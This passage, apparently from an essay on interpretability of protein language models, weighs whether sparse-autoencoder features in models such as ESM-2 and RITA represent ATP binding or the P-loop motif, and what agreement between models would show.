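One reply is that what a state represents depends on its function as well as its causes. According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it evolved to indicate. A standard objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a human being that lightning creates by accident. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so under these theories his brain states would represent nothing. Nicholas Shea allows learning to provide functions too, so Swampman's states could come to represent things as he interacts with the world.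 A trained network could also meet this weaker requirement.

However, a protein language model's training history doesn't clearly favour ATP binding over the motif. Training rewards predicting amino acids, and recognising the motif improves those predictions whether or not the loop binds ATP. The motif is the more direct explanation of the model's success, although one could argue that it is common only because it binds ATP, so binding ultimately explains why the feature is useful.

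Researchers can learn more by testing how later layers use the feature. They could increase its activation and record which predictions change. If the feature represents the motif, the predicted amino acids in the P-loop should change most. If it represents ATP binding, predictions should also change for other residues that touch ATP, including in proteins with a different binding loop. Simon and Zou used this kind of test on collagen features, and *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* steered features of the larger ESM-2 to control properties of protein structures. But even an effect on other residues could reflect inheritance, because related proteins often inherit the whole binding site.

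The clearest evidence would come from proteins in which the motif and ATP binding occur separately:

| Test protein | Binds ATP | Has the P-loop motif |
|---|---|---|
| Protein kinase, which holds ATP with a different loop | Yes | No |
| P-loop protein with a mutation elsewhere that prevents binding | No | Yes |
| P-loop protein with a mutation that breaks the motif but preserves binding | Yes | No |
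| Random chain with the motif inserted | Probably not | Yes |

A feature for ATP binding should be active in the first and third proteins, and a feature for the motif in the other two. Laboratory tests would have to confirm which variants bind ATP, and they should measure binding directly because a mutation can also destroy a protein's function by making it misfold.

Existing mutation data provide weaker evidence. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* found a link between silenced features and lost function, but a mutation in the P-loop often damages both the motif and the binding site. Only mutations that affect one without the other can show which of them the feature tracks.

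The same proteins would also test whether two models share the feature. ESM-2's feature might respond to ATP binding and RITA's to the motif, even though the two match almost perfectly on natural proteins. Some ambiguity will remain after any finite set of tests, but each test can rule out a specific alternative, which is often enough for a biologist who wants to know whether a feature can identify new binding sites.

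### Three lessons about representation learning

Agreement between models could support three conclusions. The most modest is that findings about one model transfer to another. A researcher who had worked out what ESM-2's features do could apply much of that knowledge to RITA. Findings would transfer even if the features didn't correspond to anything real, as long as both models had the same artefacts. For the same reason, a second model may be a poor check on the first one's mistakes.

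Researchers could test transfer by repeating interventions in both models, since correlated activations alone would not be enough to show it. For example, they could increase a collagen feature in ESM-2 and its match in ESM C, and see whether both models assign glycine a higher probability three positions later. They would need to do this for many features and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pairs. If 70 of 100 effects recurred for matched features and 10 of 100 for random pairs, findings would transfer fairly well between these two models.

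A stronger conclusion is that the data and task determine the features, and the random seed and architecture matter little. Developers would then know that changing what a model represents requires changing its data or task. To support this conclusion, researchers would need to show that features recur when only the seed or architecture changes, and that features differ when only the data or task changes. Comparing ESM-2 with RITA can't provide this evidence, since the two models differ in both data and task.

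The strongest conclusion that agreement could support is that proteins have a natural vocabulary, a set of properties that any competent learner would learn to represent. This is epistemic universality applied to a whole set of features. Steenwyk concludes that ESM-2 and ESM-3 share a biological vocabulary, but they could share one because they learned from similar data. Changing the training data would help distinguish these explanations, since the same features should recur only if the vocabulary is natural. The best evidence would be a match between the features of a sequence model and those of a model trained on simulated chains, followed by tests that separate each property from its correlates.

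A natural vocabulary would also require models to divide properties in the same way. If RITA had five features around the kinase binding site where ESM-2 has three, both models would represent the site, but we would have no reason to call either division natural. Agreement on the subspace these features span would show that the models share information about the site, but not that they share a vocabulary.

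Light-sensing cells evolved several times independently. Bosch and colleagues attribute this to overlapping constraints on the animals, an explanation that doesn't require a single best way to represent the world. Very different protein models might likewise share features because their tasks make similar demands. Such agreement would still support epistemic universality for a fixed task, but it wouldn't show that the same features are best for every task.

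### What features found in only one model would show

Finding a feature in only one of two models is evidence that it is not real, but how strong that evidence is depends on the matching test. In the Bayesian example, a feature found in one model has a 0.40 probability of being real. If a perfect test shows that an independent second model lacks it, the probability falls to 0.16. If the test misses half of all shared features, finding no match lowers the probability only to 0.32. A match would still raise it from 0.40 to 0.64, as long as the test misses real features and artefacts equally often. An unreliable test can therefore weaken the evidence from a missing match much more than the evidence from a match.

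The test can miss shared features if SAEs split them differently, or if it does not account for the kind of rotation between networks that *Features of SAEs are universal* reports. Researchers should therefore check whether a linear map can recover a feature before concluding that a model lacks it.

If a feature really is missing, the difference may be random or systematic. Bosch and colleagues use the name "Anna Karenina scenario" for the view that unshared representations are mostly errors, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. One of their counterexamples is that most conventionally trained image networks rely heavily on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on shape.

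Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by training five masked and five left-to-right models on the same protein sequences. If a feature appeared in only one of the ten, it would probably be an accident of that training run. If it appeared in all five masked models and none of the left-to-right ones, the likely cause would be the training task or reading direction. This experiment would also help explain the difference in structural locality that *Structural Locality Differentiates Residue-Tokenised Bidirectional and Causal Protein Language Model Families* found between ESM-2 and RITA.

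If masked and left-to-right models learned systematically different features, researchers could still generalise from one masked model to another, but would need to study left-to-right models separately. Such differences would also suggest that what a network represents depends on more than proteins and sequence data.

They would count against epistemic universality only if left-to-right models predicted ATP binding just as well without the feature. If those models predicted binding less well, the feature might be real and they might have failed to learn it.

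Features found in only one model could also be useful for purposes that researchers haven't tested, since the test Steenwyk reports for such features covered only functional sites. Bosch and colleagues favour a pragmatist view, in which a representation is good if it helps a system achieve its goals, and several different representations can be equally good. One could test this view on protein models by removing each model's unique features and measuring which of that model's predictions get worse. If removing them had no more effect than removing random directions of the same size, they would probably be noise, but if it consistently harmed predictions for one kind of protein, they would be part of how that model works.
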